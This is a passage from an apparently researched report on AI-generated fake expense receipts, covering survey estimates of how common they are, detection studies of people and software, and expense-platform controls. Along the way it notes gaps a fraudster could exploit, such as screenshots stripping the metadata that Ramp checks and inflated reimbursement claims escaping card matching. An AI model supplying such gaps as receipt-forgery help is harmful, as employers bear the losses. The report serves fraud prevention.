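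Other surveys measure worry more than fraud. In one published by Accounting Today, 67% of chief financial officers thought it likely that employees in their organisation were using AI to falsify expenses, while one respondent in ten knew of it happening. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 750 US finance staff by Yooz, which sells payment automation. It found that 70% worked for an organisation that had experienced an attempted payment fraud in two years "or could not rule one out", so the figure may include organisations that experienced none.

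Thrift also cites an unattributed estimate that companies' total exposure to travel and expense fraud is $3.5 billion, of which about $175 million, or 5%, is tied to AI-generated documents. That share is far below 71%, but exposure is not the same as loss, and it is hard to give the estimate much weight without an account of its method.

### Emburse's four in ten

Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports that 40% of US respondents and 29% of UK respondents said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. Emburse, which sells expense software, commissioned the agency Atomik Research to survey 1,000 professionally employed adults in each country online between 5 and 8 May 2026. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) gives the combined figure as 34%.

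The press release divides the 40% of American respondents who had made a fake into 19% who had made up a purchase, 15% who had inflated the value of a real one, and 6% who had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Since these add up to 40%, they are shares of all the American respondents. PYMNTS and Thrift both treat them as shares of only those who had made a fake, which would reduce the first group from 19% of respondents to about 8%.

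Emburse isn't consistent about the 19% either. Its longer article applies the figure to people who wanted a larger reimbursement than the original purchase, but that describes an inflated expense, which the press release puts at 15%. The British announcement, Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*, refers to people who used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts "to top up their salary". The first phrase covers more than generating receipts, while the second would exclude anyone replacing a lost one. None of the three pages includes the survey question, so it is unclear exactly what people were admitting to.

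According to the press release, 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts. It is hard to believe that so many office workers did this when a free chatbot can make fake receipts, so this answer also makes the whole survey harder to trust.

One possible reason is that some people click through online surveys without reading the questions. Careless answers distort the results most when the behaviour is rare. If one respondent in five answered yes or no at random, about 10% of all respondents would say yes even if nobody had ever forged a receipt. Emburse's stated margin of error, plus or minus three percentage points, covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not careless or untrue answers.

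Admitted cheating was also common before AI. UTS cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud, and reports that 42% of UK public-sector decision makers admitted to submitting fraudulent claims.

Emburse's surveys show little change over time. In 2026, 27% of the Americans surveyed said they had passed off personal purchases as business expenses because of their financial circumstances, three points more than in a similar survey in January 2024. That difference is within ordinary sampling error for two samples of about 1,000, and a different polling company, YouGov, carried out the earlier survey. The figure might have risen more if AI had led many honest employees to start cheating, but it covers only one kind of cheating, which does not require a false document.

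### Four in ten employees, or four per company

AppZen found about four people per company who had submitted an AI-generated receipt, but Emburse's result implies far more. If 10,000 people at the Fortune 10 company file expense claims, which is probably a low guess, Emburse's combined rate of 34% would mean that 3,400 of them had made a fake receipt with AI. AppZen found 142, about one twenty-fourth of that number.

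Timing explains little of the difference. Emburse asked whether people had ever done it, but image models became good at making receipts only in 2025, so its answers cover roughly the same period as AppZen's count. The populations differ more, because AppZen's customers pay for software that checks receipts, and employees who know this may be less inclined to try. The company's staff also work in 22 countries, whereas Emburse surveyed people in two.

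Some of Emburse's respondents may have made a fake receipt without submitting it. An employee who had read about AI-generated receipts might well ask a chatbot for one out of curiosity, and could then truthfully answer yes.

AppZen must also miss some fakes. For both figures to be right in the example, it would have to miss 96% of the people who made them. Anyone who submits several fakes gives the software several chances to catch them, so it would have to miss an even higher proportion of the receipts. That is possible for a system that runs its AI check only on claims that already look suspicious.

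Colleagues also don't report everything they see. The title of Medius' *87% of Finance Professionals Have Ignored Fraudulent Expenses, Reimbursements, or Claims* (2026) gives its main finding. But the figure isn't specific to AI, and it might include people who have ignored only one doubtful claim in their whole career.

The true rate is probably well below Emburse's 34% and above what AppZen detected. Emburse's survey looks like the weaker evidence, mainly because of the 9% who claimed to have built their own tools. AppZen examined actual receipts, although the published accounts don't report how many of the 1,471 were later confirmed as false by an employer.

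### Cases from fraud examiners

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is the best source that doesn't sell receipt-checking tools. Its 2026 report includes 306 cases of expense-reimbursement fraud but gives no count of how many involved AI. ACFE asks examiners how the fraudster concealed the scheme, and the answer options distinguish physical documents from electronic ones. Fraudsters created false electronic documents in 28% of all fraud cases in the report, and altered electronic documents in 28% as well. A receipt image from GPT-4o and one from a template website would both count as electronic documents.

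The report also covers cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which is mostly too early to capture receipts made with GPT-4o. Expense fraud typically goes undetected for 18 months, so a fraud discovered in September 2025 would have begun around March 2024, a year before GPT-4o could produce a convincing receipt.

The results show no sign of a surge. Billing fraud, in which someone gets an employer to pay a false or inflated invoice, made up 21% of cases. Billing and expense fraud together made up 34%, compared with 35% in the previous edition, according to UTS. The median loss for all kinds of fraud fell from $145,000 in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) to $104,000. Given the dates, these figures are only weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

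The frauds in ACFE's report are also much larger than the ones AppZen finds. The typical expense fraud in the report cost the employer $1,900 a month, while the 745 employees in AppZen's count claimed an average of $199 each in total. ACFE's median loss of $36,000 equals 1,125 fakes at AppZen's median of $32.

The next edition of ACFE's report, due in 2028, should include frauds that began after image models could forge receipts. But if most of the new fraud consists of small claims by people who do it once or twice, even that edition will probably miss most of it, because few employers would pay a fraud examiner to investigate a $199 fraud.

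## How well people and software detect false documents

AppZen's figures cover only the fakes its software recognised. In 2026, several research teams tested how well people and software can tell false documents from genuine ones.

A checker can accept a false document or reject a genuine one, so researchers report two figures. Recall is the share of false documents flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine documents flagged. Neither figure means much alone, because flagging every document gives a recall of 100% and flagging none gives a false positive rate of 0%.

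### Receipts that a model drew from nothing

Zhang and colleagues mixed their 935 GPT-4o receipts with 300 photos of genuine receipts from public collections. In February 2026 they showed all 1,235 images to five AI models that can read pictures. Each model had to rate from 1 to 5 how real each receipt looked, check the sums and the tax, and check whether the address, goods and date were plausible. It then judged whether AI had made the image.

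Accuracy varied widely between the models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, flagging 909 of the 935 false receipts (97.2%) and wrongly flagging 21 of the 300 genuine ones (7.0%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 80.7% of the fakes but wrongly flagged just 2.3% of the genuine receipts. xAI's Grok 4 missed only one fake, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 90.3% of the genuine receipts. Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes.

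Thirty people from a crowdsourcing platform rated the same images, about 100 each, and typically spent 14 seconds on each one. Zhang and colleagues asked them how real each receipt looked and counted any score of 3 or below as a verdict of "fake", a cut-off fixed in advance. People had a recall of 77.0% and a false positive rate of 12.0%, but these results depend heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 2 would have given 48.5% and 6.0%, and a cut-off of 4 would have given 93.1% and 30.7%.

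The raters were better than any of the models at noticing that a receipt looked wrong. On average they scored genuine receipts 1.87 points higher than false ones, compared with 1.38 points for Claude. Claude did better overall because it also checked the arithmetic, and it flagged a wrong sum on 97.2% of the false receipts. The raters had instructions to judge only appearance, but an accountant with a calculator and a few minutes could have found many of the same errors.

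The arithmetic results are uncertain because nobody independently checked the sums. LLaMA passed the arithmetic on 89% of the same false receipts, so at least one of the models was badly wrong. Some of the reported tax errors may also come from the design of the experiment. The researchers asked for 8.25% tax on every receipt, but a few of the shops were in Australia and Britain, where that rate is wrong. All the false receipts were PNG files and all the genuine ones were JPEGs, so the models may have responded to differences in compression that would not separate genuine expense claims from false ones.

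Experienced checkers may also do better than crowd workers with 14 seconds per image. In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and tech, said he had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool him. He suggests checking whether the VAT and store numbers are there, and whether the creases and stains look too uniform, since real receipts wear unevenly. However, he could not know about any fake that had already fooled him, and he was speaking in November 2025, five months before GPT-Image-2 came out.

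### If one receipt in a hundred is false

Three quarters of the images in Zhang and colleagues' test were false, but most receipts that employees submit are genuine. At the same error rates, a flagged receipt from an employee is therefore much less likely to be false than a flagged image in the test.

Suppose an employer receives 100,000 receipts, of which 1,000 (1%) are false. At the error rates measured in the test, Claude would correctly flag 972 of the false receipts and wrongly flag 6,930 (7%) of the 99,000 genuine ones. Only about 12% of its 7,902 flags would be correct, compared with about 98% in the test.

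| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | False receipts caught, of 1,000 | Genuine receipts flagged, of 99,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 972 | 6,930 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 807 | 2,277 | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 530 | 5,643 | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 999 | 89,397 | 1% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 114 | 1,683 | 6% |
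| Human raters | 77.0% | 12.0% | 770 | 11,880 | 6% |

An employer who treated each of Claude's flags as proof would reject about seven genuine receipts for every fake one. Gemini would be the better choice if false accusations would do serious harm, even though it misses seven times as many fakes as Claude.

The 12% is uncertain because it rests on a test of 300 genuine receipts, 21 of which were wrongly flagged. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true false positive rate for receipts like these is between 4.4% and 10.0%. At those two rates, 18% and 9% of the flags would be correct, respectively. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 1%. A test with 300 genuine receipts is too small to establish a rate that low, since only about three wrong flags would be expected.

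Flags can still help an employer decide which receipts to check. In the example, the employer would have 7,902 receipts to examine instead of 100,000, and the 92,098 that the software passed would contain only 28 fakes. If a clerk spends five minutes on each flagged receipt, the checks would take about 660 hours. At AppZen's average of $101 a receipt, they would stop about $98,000 in false claims, or roughly $149 per hour of checking.

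The benefit shrinks quickly when fakes are rarer. AppZen's technology chief says fakes are an extremely small percentage of receipts, which could well mean less than 1%. If one receipt in 1,000 were false, only one flag in 73 would be right. The clerk would still spend about 590 hours on flags but would stop only $9,800 in claims, or about $17 an hour.

### When the sums are right

These calculations assume that the software still catches 97% of the fakes. That figure came from receipts made by GPT-Image-1, which got the arithmetic wrong because it drew numbers without calculating them. Zhang and colleagues expect arithmetic errors to become less useful for detection as image models improve.

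To estimate how much detection would suffer without the arithmetic checks, the researchers recounted their results. A model got credit for flagging a receipt only if it had scored the receipt's appearance at 2 or below, or had found something wrong with the address, goods or date. They measured this with F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are right, where 1 is perfect. Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. The researchers call the top models "surprisingly resilient".

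Three quarters of the collection was fake, so a checker that called every image fake without looking at it would have an F1 of 0.862. That is higher than Gemini's score without arithmetic, so the result looks less reassuring.

The recount still included factual mistakes. Claude had found at least one on 83% of the false receipts, and Gemini on 79%. Some were doubtful addresses, which a forger can easily avoid by using a real restaurant's address. Using the appearance scores alone, with the same cut-off of 2, Claude would have caught 52% of the fakes and Gemini none. With a cut-off of 3, they would have caught 97% and 62%. But even the appearance scores may depend on the arithmetic. Each model gave all its answers about a receipt together, so a wrong total could have lowered the score for appearance.

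The recount used the old images, so it could not show how the models would handle receipts with correct sums from a better generator. *Beyond Natural Images*, a paper by researchers mainly at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, provides some evidence on the newer generator. It tested nine existing detection programs, which look for statistical traces of AI in the pixels and don't check sums. One test used 1,000 documents that GPT-Image-2 had generated from scratch and 1,000 genuine ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Eight of the nine detectors scored between 47% and 51%, and the ninth, Effort, scored 74%.

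*A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026) also found uneven results with GPT-Image-2. In its collection of 8,602 images, which includes receipts, posters and tables, detectors that did well on one type of image often failed on another. Even the best conventional detector became much less reliable after JPEG compression, which many receipt photos undergo before anyone checks them.

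Fully synthetic receipts therefore seem to have been easy to catch in early 2026 mainly because of mistakes in their content. The pixels alone gave much weaker evidence, at least to the detectors available when GPT-Image-2 came out.

### Finding one altered number

A receipt with one altered field gives a checker much less to work with, because almost everything else in the picture is real.

Wu and colleagues tested three detectors on 812 of their altered images and the 812 genuine originals. TruFor is a general program that looks for inconsistencies in the faint noise a camera leaves across a picture. DocTamper was trained on conventionally edited documents. They asked the third detector, GPT-4o, to judge whether a number had been digitally altered and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

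The results are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered document a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. TruFor scored 0.751, DocTamper 0.563 and GPT-4o 0.509. On their developers' own tests, TruFor had reached 0.96 and DocTamper 0.98.

DocTamper did badly because it learned to recognise traces of copying and pasting, which an image model doesn't leave. According to Wu and colleagues, TruFor's method is also poorly suited to redrawn pixels, because the noise in those pixels is much like the noise in the genuine pixels around them. The altered field took up only about 1% of the typical image, and the researchers had to shrink each image to fit TruFor's limit of 1,024 pixels a side. Some of the scanned forms were more than 7,000 pixels tall, so an altered digit may have been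 only a few pixels high after shrinking.

TruFor was better at locating the altered area than at classifying the whole image. Wu and colleagues measured its pixel-level AUC at 0.916. The program detected some signal in the right place but did not convert it into a confident classification of the image, and the researchers think recalibration might recover much of the lost performance.

GPT-4o could have used arithmetic here too, but often there was no sum to check. About a third of the altered fields in the collection were phone numbers or numbers in an address. A forger who wanted money would change the total, and a checker who added up the prices might notice. GPT-4o's score may therefore be worse than it would be on actual expense fraud.

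TruFor's earlier score of 0.96 came from ordinary photographs with conventional edits, so the experiment also can't show whether TruFor's performance dropped because AI made the changes or because the images were documents. Testing it on hand-edited documents would help separate these causes.

GPT-Image-2 made false documents harder to detect. The follow-up study, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), used more than 3,000 documents that the model had altered. According to ChannelNews, people identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. TruFor's AUC was 0.599, well below its score on the earlier edits, and DocTamper's was 0.585. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine, and more detailed instructions made its results worse. The model is therefore of little use to forgers checking their fakes or employers checking receipts.

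These experiments used different detectors on different images, so they don't establish that altered fields are always harder to detect than whole synthetic documents. *Beyond Natural Images* tested the same nine detectors on both kinds of forgery, made with the same generators. With Google's Nano-Banana-2, the detectors' average accuracy was 56% on whole documents and 51% on edited ones. With ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, there was almost no difference, and the best detector was right more than 99% of the time on both.

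One likely reason is that some editing models redraw the whole image even when the user asks to change one number, which leaves traces throughout it. Wu and colleagues kept the original pixels outside the altered field. An edit may therefore be easier or harder to detect depending on both the model used and how much of the image it changed.

### Why documents are harder than photographs

Simiao Ren of Scam AI, who has a commercial interest in the results, co-wrote the GPT-4o receipt study and both studies of altered fields. None of these studies shows that Scam AI's own products would do better. *Beyond Natural Images* matters partly because it comes from another team and reports broadly similar results.

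That team also tested whether generated documents are harder to detect than other generated images. It took 545 camera photos of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, and had the same image models regenerate each one. Across six detectors, AUC averaged about 0.07 lower for documents than for scenes. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine images, DDA, the strongest of the six, caught 73% of the regenerated scenes and 59% of the regenerated documents.

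Blank paper partly explains why detectors miss fake documents. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the image, which usually works for a landscape because there is texture everywhere. In a document, the traces of AI are concentrated around the edges of the letters, and the square may contain few letters. DDA caught 45% of the fakes when given a part of the document with no text, and 63% when given the part with the densest text.

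The same study suggests that a detector also needs different settings for different documents. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the researchers had to set one detector's cut-off at 0.779 for blank areas and 0.214 for areas full of text. A company that left the detector on a standard setting of 0.5 would get too many false alarms on some documents and miss too many fakes on others.

The worst failures were on "born-digital" images, which never passed through a camera, such as invoices saved directly from a computer. When the altered files had been edited with an image model called Qwen-Image-Edit, DDA was right only 24% of the time. Half the files were genuine, so a result this far below 50% means that DDA flagged genuine files more often than altered ones. It had probably learned what camera photos look like and flagged clean digital images because they looked different. For an employer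 checking emailed invoices, it would be less accurate than random guessing.

### What training on documents can achieve

Detectors can do better than this with suitable training. *Beyond Natural Images* introduces a detector trained on 46,000 photos of documents and on an image model's reconstructions of them. It examines the part of each picture with the most text. Across all the types of forgery in the study, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best existing detector. On whole documents generated by GPT-Image-2, it was right 84% of the time, while most of the others performed at about chance.

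The gain was uneven, however. The new detector was right 94% of the time on edits by one open model but only 61% on edits by Nano-Banana-2. On born-digital files that Nano-Banana-2 had edited, it was right exactly 50% of the time.

In *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled DanceText, a collection of almost 794,000 false images and 145,000 genuine ones in 108 categories, and used it to train a detector called DS-Net. To stop the detector from memorising what fake documents from a few generators look like, they also trained it on false images without text. They shuffled pieces of these images to make the subject unrecognisable, so that the detector had to rely on traces of generation.

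DS-Net classified each image as genuine, entirely generated or partly edited, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Its accuracy was 93% on new images from familiar generators and 81% on images from generators it had never seen. When both the generator and the type of image were unfamiliar, accuracy fell to 68%. On forgeries people made by hand with four commercial apps, accuracy was 62%, and DS-Net rarely located the altered text. Older methods trained on the same data did worse on nearly all of these tests.

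The commercial apps are probably closest to what a fraudulent employee would use. A detection company would have to keep collecting examples from each new app and image model, and its detector would be weakest just after a new app or model came out.

Some commercial detectors already do well under ordinary conditions. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* tested seven of them on 1,563 genuine images and 7,815 that five image models had generated or edited. The best three caught 98%, 90% and 90% of the AI images, while some of the others had little or no predictive value. The collection includes 183 receipts on which the models were told to double every price. Checking the sums would not expose such a change, because a bill with every price doubled still adds up. The overall rates cover pictures of food, cars and building sites as well as receipts. Succinct Labs, which favours cryptographic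 proof of an image's origin over detection, found that simple changes to the images greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy.

### Checking whether documents contradict themselves

Software can also check a document's contents rather than its pixels. A program extracts the text and applies rules, for example that the prices must add up to the subtotal. This costs almost nothing per receipt, and the program can show which rule a flagged receipt broke.

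*Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks passports, birth certificates and driving licences using rules that programmers wrote by hand. One rule tests whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country. Another compares a document's number with those of similar documents, because offices often issue numbers in sequence and a number that is too high for its date is suspicious. The researchers trained small language models to write new rules, which experts could read and correct before anyone relied on them.

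A preliminary test measured whether the models could write working code for the system, not how well they detected false documents. The better model succeeded at all the easy and medium tasks and 70% of the hard ones. The researchers warn that a document that breaks a rule may still be genuine. The same is true of receipts, where a discount, a handwritten tip or a smudged digit can make an honest bill appear not to add up.

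A study of loan documents shows how much people can miss without such rules. Ren and colleagues gave each of three freelancers, all former underwriters or loan processors, a package of bank statements, payslips and tax forms that AI agents had altered. They were not told that the documents were false, and had to carry out an ordinary loan review and report any problems, including doubts about authenticity.

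The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked the file as clear in 115 of them. In 14 (10.6%), the reviewer gave a reason that matched an actual alteration. All 14 reasons involved mismatched numbers. Nine concerned an account number that differed within one file, three concerned a taxpayer number that differed between files, and two concerned letters about an account that didn't match the accompanying statement.

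Looking for visual flaws did not help. In seven of the successful cases, the reviewer also flagged transactions that looked cropped or an inconsistent background, but the bank's genuine statements have the same features. Three other files aroused suspicion only because of unusual but real details. One was a tax form with amounts under a dollar, which looked as if digits were missing.

The reviewers usually missed contradictions. They reported 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the package. To notice the second kind, a reviewer had to remember a number from one document while reading another, perhaps 30 files later. Software that listed every account and taxpayer number side by side would be much better at this. The remaining 31 files had no such contradictions, and none of the reviewers' reasons matched an alteration in them.

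The study is small, and its 10.6% is not an error rate for the lending industry. Each reviewer saw a different package, and all the documents came from one person. Ren, who works for Scam AI, alone decided whether a reviewer's reason matched an alteration. One reviewer corrected a mislabelled results sheet, which changed 18 verdicts from suspicious to clear. A real lender might have phoned the bank or made other checks before approving a loan.

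The packages also contained no genuine files, so the study could not measure a false positive rate. Software that flagged every mismatch would flag some honest applicants, but Ren and colleagues did not measure how many. Honest applicants may have several accounts or have moved house, and banks hide different digits of the same account number.

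## What expense platforms and employers changed

Expense platforms began adding checks for AI-generated receipts almost as soon as GPT-4o could draw them. Ramp, which issues company cards and sells expense software, built its first check in 24 hours, according to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts*. Expensify added one in April 2025. That September, SAP Concur extended its check to everyone using Verify, its automated auditing tool, according to The New York Times. Most of these companies now sell a mixture of checks that use different evidence and so fail in different ways.

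### What the checks rely on

Ramp's check was quick to build because it looks for marks left by image generators only in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. Dave Wieseneck, who manages Ramp's own use of its product, called the check a first line of defence and compared it to locking the front door, which stops a casual thief but not a professional. Ramp's help page *Automatically flag transactions with policy flags* still describes the flag in terms of metadata. Under its rules, a flag clears when the employee uploads a new receipt that complies with company policy. An employee whose fake receipt is flagged could apparently upload a screenshot of it instead, since taking a screenshot strips the metadata. If the employer chooses to treat the flag as a warning, Ramp still approves the expense automatically.

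Other checks examine the image itself. SAP Concur trains a model on past receipts, including confirmed AI-generated ones, and uses it alongside metadata. Veryfi, which sells software for reading receipts, uses several models to look for patterns in the pixels. Veryfi's *Detecting the Fakes* describes how the company's model recognised a fake despite added noise and distortion, partly because its contrast was "too perfect for a scanned receipt". But a genuine PDF receipt emailed by a hotel also has perfect contrast, because it was never scanned.

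Software can also check what the receipt contains. AppZen tests whether the amounts add up, whether any of the usual details are missing, and how the receipt compares with genuine ones from the same merchant. That comparison is more likely to catch an invented receipt than a real one with an altered total, because the altered one already has the merchant's layout. Emburse flags vendors that it can't validate through public sources, which could include a genuine market stall with no website.

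Nam, who leads applied AI at Expensify, says in *The AI-generated fraud threat* that the company's software can find a receipt that two employees have both claimed, even after slight changes. This works best against people who reuse a real receipt, since an image model can generate a new one for every claim. Nam also says AI-generated receipts have correct tax calculations, while AppZen treats wrong sums as a warning sign. Nam may be describing newer image models than AppZen is.

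Some checks rely on spending patterns more than on the receipt. AppZen looks for employees who repeatedly claim just under a limit, use digital wallets unusually often or spend more than their colleagues. Expensify looks for bursts of claims and for expenses in different cities on the same day. Such checks can catch a forger whose receipts all look perfect, but they also flag honest employees, such as a salesman who has lunch in Boston and dinner in Chicago.

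The remaining checks compare a claim with a record from someone else, usually a card company. Sometimes the platform can also get the receipt without going through the employee. Ramp creates and attaches the receipt for prepaid trips booked through its own travel service, and can pull receipts directly from some travel agencies, according to its *Troubleshooting transaction receipt matching*. SAP Concur advises employers to require electronic receipts where possible. Electronic receipts help against forgery only if the merchant or agency sends the file straight to the platform, because an employee who forwards a PDF could have edited it first.

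Platforms also have to decide when to reveal what they found. *Pre-submit receipt check*, by juliadama of SAP Concur's release team, describes a tool that compares the receipt with the expense while the employee is still filling in the claim. It suggests corrections but doesn't block submission. This saves honest employees from having reports returned, but it could also show a forger which mistakes to fix. Emburse warns users about missing item details before they submit, but runs its fake-receipt check only afterwards and shows the result to the approver.

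### What the vendors have shown

In their descriptions of these checks, AppZen, Ramp, SAP Concur, Emburse and Expensify don't cite an independent test or give a recall or false positive rate. Succinct Labs compared seven commercial detectors on image detection, but didn't test a complete expense system with card records and claim histories.

SAP Concur reports that Verify has flagged about 1% of the receipts it reviewed as potentially AI-generated, roughly 18 times the detection rate of its earlier checks for known receipt websites. If Verify flags 1,000 of 100,000 receipts, it can't wrongly flag much more than 1% of genuine ones, well below Claude's 7% false positive rate in the GPT-4o receipt test. But if it wrongly flags even 0.5% of genuine receipts, about half of those 1,000 flags are wrong. The 18-fold increase doesn't measure what share of the fakes Verify catches, because the earlier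 checks were for something else.

Nam reports that the number of fakes Expensify detects has nearly doubled every month since it introduced AI detection "toward the end of last year". That is later than the April launch reported by The New York Times, so he may be referring to a newer version. He gives no starting number, so the increase could be from two receipts to four or from 2,000 to 4,000. The count might also be rising simply because the detector's developers are improving it.

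An employer has to trust the vendor more on some checks than on others. A clerk can confirm with a calculator that a bill doesn't add up, or open two claims and see the same receipt in both, but can do much less to verify a score from an image model.

### Matching a claim to a card payment

Suppose the saleswoman from the earlier example pays for her $100 dinner with a company card. The restaurant's payment system sends details of the sale through the card network to the card issuer, which passes them to the employer's expense software. According to Stripe's *The Transaction object*, a technical reference for businesses that issue cards through Stripe, such a record includes the amount, the date, the card used, and the merchant's name, business category and location, although some merchant details may be blank.

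The employer then needs to match the payment to a receipt. Ramp's software reads the amount, merchant and date from the receipt and looks for a corresponding card charge. According to Ramp's *Receipt verification*, the amount and either the merchant or the date must match, and a date within one day of the charge counts. A receipt that passes gets a green "Auto-verified" label. A $100 receipt from one restaurant would therefore pass for a $100 charge at another on the same evening, though Ramp sells a separate flag that compares all three details.

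Honest receipts sometimes fail to match the charge. If an employee forwards a receipt before the charge appears, Ramp may attach it to an older payment to the same merchant. A restaurant may also print the bill before the customer adds a tip. In Ramp Community's *Receipts with incorrect amounts should not be auto-verified! (not IRS compliant)*, customers complained that the software had given receipts the green label even when the amounts differed. They worried that accountants and managers would see the label and not look closely at the receipt. A Ramp product manager replied that tips could make a correct receipt differ from the charge, but agreed that the company could handle this better.

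A match is good evidence that the card paid that merchant about that much on about that date, but weak evidence that the receipt is genuine. The saleswoman knows what the restaurant charged, so she can ask an image model for a receipt with that total. She might do this if the $100 paid for a birthday dinner with her family and she wanted it to look like a business meal for two.

| Question | Typical card record | Genuine restaurant receipt |
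|---|---|---|
| Who received the money? | Merchant's name, category and location | Restaurant's name and address |
| How much was it? | Amount charged to the card | Amount of the bill, perhaps before the tip |
| What did she buy? | Usually only the merchant's category | Food and drink, if itemised |
| Who was it for? | Cardholder, but not the guests | Perhaps the number of guests |
| Did she get a refund? | A separate record, which may not link to the purchase | Unknown when the restaurant prints it |

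Card records can include more detail than this if the merchant supplies it. Stripe's fields include a flight's passenger and route, the number of nights in a hotel, and a list of items with descriptions of up to 26 characters. Visa charges US merchants lower fees on many business-card payments if they send item lists. According to Stripe's *Understand the Visa Commercial Enhanced Data Program (CEDP)*, the current version of this program began in October 2025. But Forward's guide for merchants, *VISA Commercial Card Data Requirements*, lists restaurants, hotels, airlines and car-rental companies among the businesses that can't qualify. Employers may therefore receive item lists for purchases such as printers but not for restaurant meals.

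If the saleswoman cancels a $600 hotel booking after her employer has reimbursed her, the hotel may refund the money to her personal card. The receipt and payment were real, so examining them again won't reveal that she kept the $600. With a company card, the refund normally goes back to the employer's account, but if the merchant gives her store credit instead, the card data might show no refund. Ramp's *Receipt Compliance* explains that a receipt stays attached to the original charge even after a refund. An auditor vouching that charge has to search for the refund separately.

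### One inflated receipt and one cash claim

Suppose a saleswoman pays $100 for a client dinner with her own card, has an AI model raise the prices and total on the receipt to $180, and claims $180 back. The receipt adds up, the restaurant is real, and her manager knows she met a client that evening, so the claim may look legitimate. With a company card, she would gain nothing by changing the total, because her employer pays the card issuer the $100 charged.

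The card company's record would expose the extra $80 only if the employer could see it. Ramp's receipt-mismatch flag doesn't apply to reimbursements, which are the claims where an employee gains by inflating a receipt. Expensify lets employees import their personal cards, and Expensify Community's *Expensify Guaranteed Receipt* describes how the software merges each imported payment with its receipt. If importing is optional, a dishonest employee will leave out the card she used for the dinner. An employer could instead require a card statement with every large claim, but an employee might forge that too.

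Even a clear mismatch needs an explanation before anyone calls it fraud. Here the receipt is for $80 more than the card payment. A tip would more easily explain a card payment larger than the receipt, but the saleswoman may have paid the other $80 in cash or on a second card, and could show a statement for it.

Suppose an employee submits an AI-generated receipt for a $40 taxi ride that she says she paid for in cash. There is no card payment to compare it with. Expensify told a customer that it had no way to validate a cash expense beyond the receipt image. Her employer can check whether she was travelling that day and whether $40 is a normal fare for the distance, but this shows only whether the journey is plausible. A record of a cash withdrawal would add little because it wouldn't show where the money went. The best remaining source is the taxi company, if the receipt names a real one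 that keeps trip records.

A false cash claim can also duplicate a real card payment. If an employee pays for dinner with the company card and then submits the same receipt for reimbursement, Ramp can flag the duplicate. Ramp told a customer in Ramp Community that it has no fully reliable automated way to spot such a claim without a matching receipt. A new AI-generated receipt for the same dinner might be just as hard to spot, especially if the employee changed the total.

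### Changing the expense policy

Requiring employees to use company cards removes most of the opportunity to inflate a receipt. Emburse recommends that employers use these cards more widely and repay employees faster when they spend their own money, partly because employees who wait too long for repayment can owe interest on work expenses. Emburse sells a card programme, so it benefits from this advice, but the argument that cards make receipts harder to inflate doesn't depend on its survey.

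Company cards don't prevent personal spending, and in one respect they make it easier, because the employer's money is spent before anyone reviews the purchase. Employers can block some types of merchant in advance. Ramp, for example, automatically declines payments to casinos and dating services. But blocking by merchant type can't distinguish a client dinner from a birthday dinner at the same restaurant. Some purchases still need cash, so a company that switches to cards should pay particular attention to the remaining reimbursement claims.

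A flat daily allowance removes the need for meal receipts. The employee gets, say, $60 for each day of travel and keeps whatever she doesn't spend, so she gains nothing from a false lunch receipt. The employer only needs to know that she made the trip, which it can often confirm from a booking or a client meeting. She can still lie about the number of days.

A generous allowance may cost much more than the fraud it prevents. If employees spend an average of $50 a day, a $60 allowance costs an extra $10,000 over 1,000 travel days. If employees would otherwise have submitted a wholly false $60 claim on 1% of those days, the fraud would have cost $600. Allowances make more sense if the employer sets them close to actual spending or saves a lot of time on reviewing receipts.

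Employers can also lower the amount below which software approves a claim automatically. Managers then review more of the small fakes, along with every genuine claim between the new limit and the old one. Since a manager may not recognise a fake by eye, the lower limit helps mainly if they compare the claim with a calendar or card record.

Employers can put every claim at some risk of being checked, without reviewing them all, by following up on a random sample. An employer might choose 5% of receipts at random and ask each merchant whether it issued a bill with that number, date and total. If merchants always answer correctly, an employee who submits two fakes has about a 10% chance of getting caught, while one who submits 45 has about a 90% chance. But some merchants won't answer or will no longer have the record. The person checking should also look up the merchant's phone number independently,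 because the one on a fake receipt could belong to the forger.

Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts* recommends that employers require advance approval for significant purchases and set clear rules on how they will respond to fraud. It also advises training managers to notice odd fonts and a glossy appearance, although it warns that the human eye can't detect AI receipts. Given how people performed in the tests, advance approval is probably more useful than this training.

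### Which receipts tax law still requires

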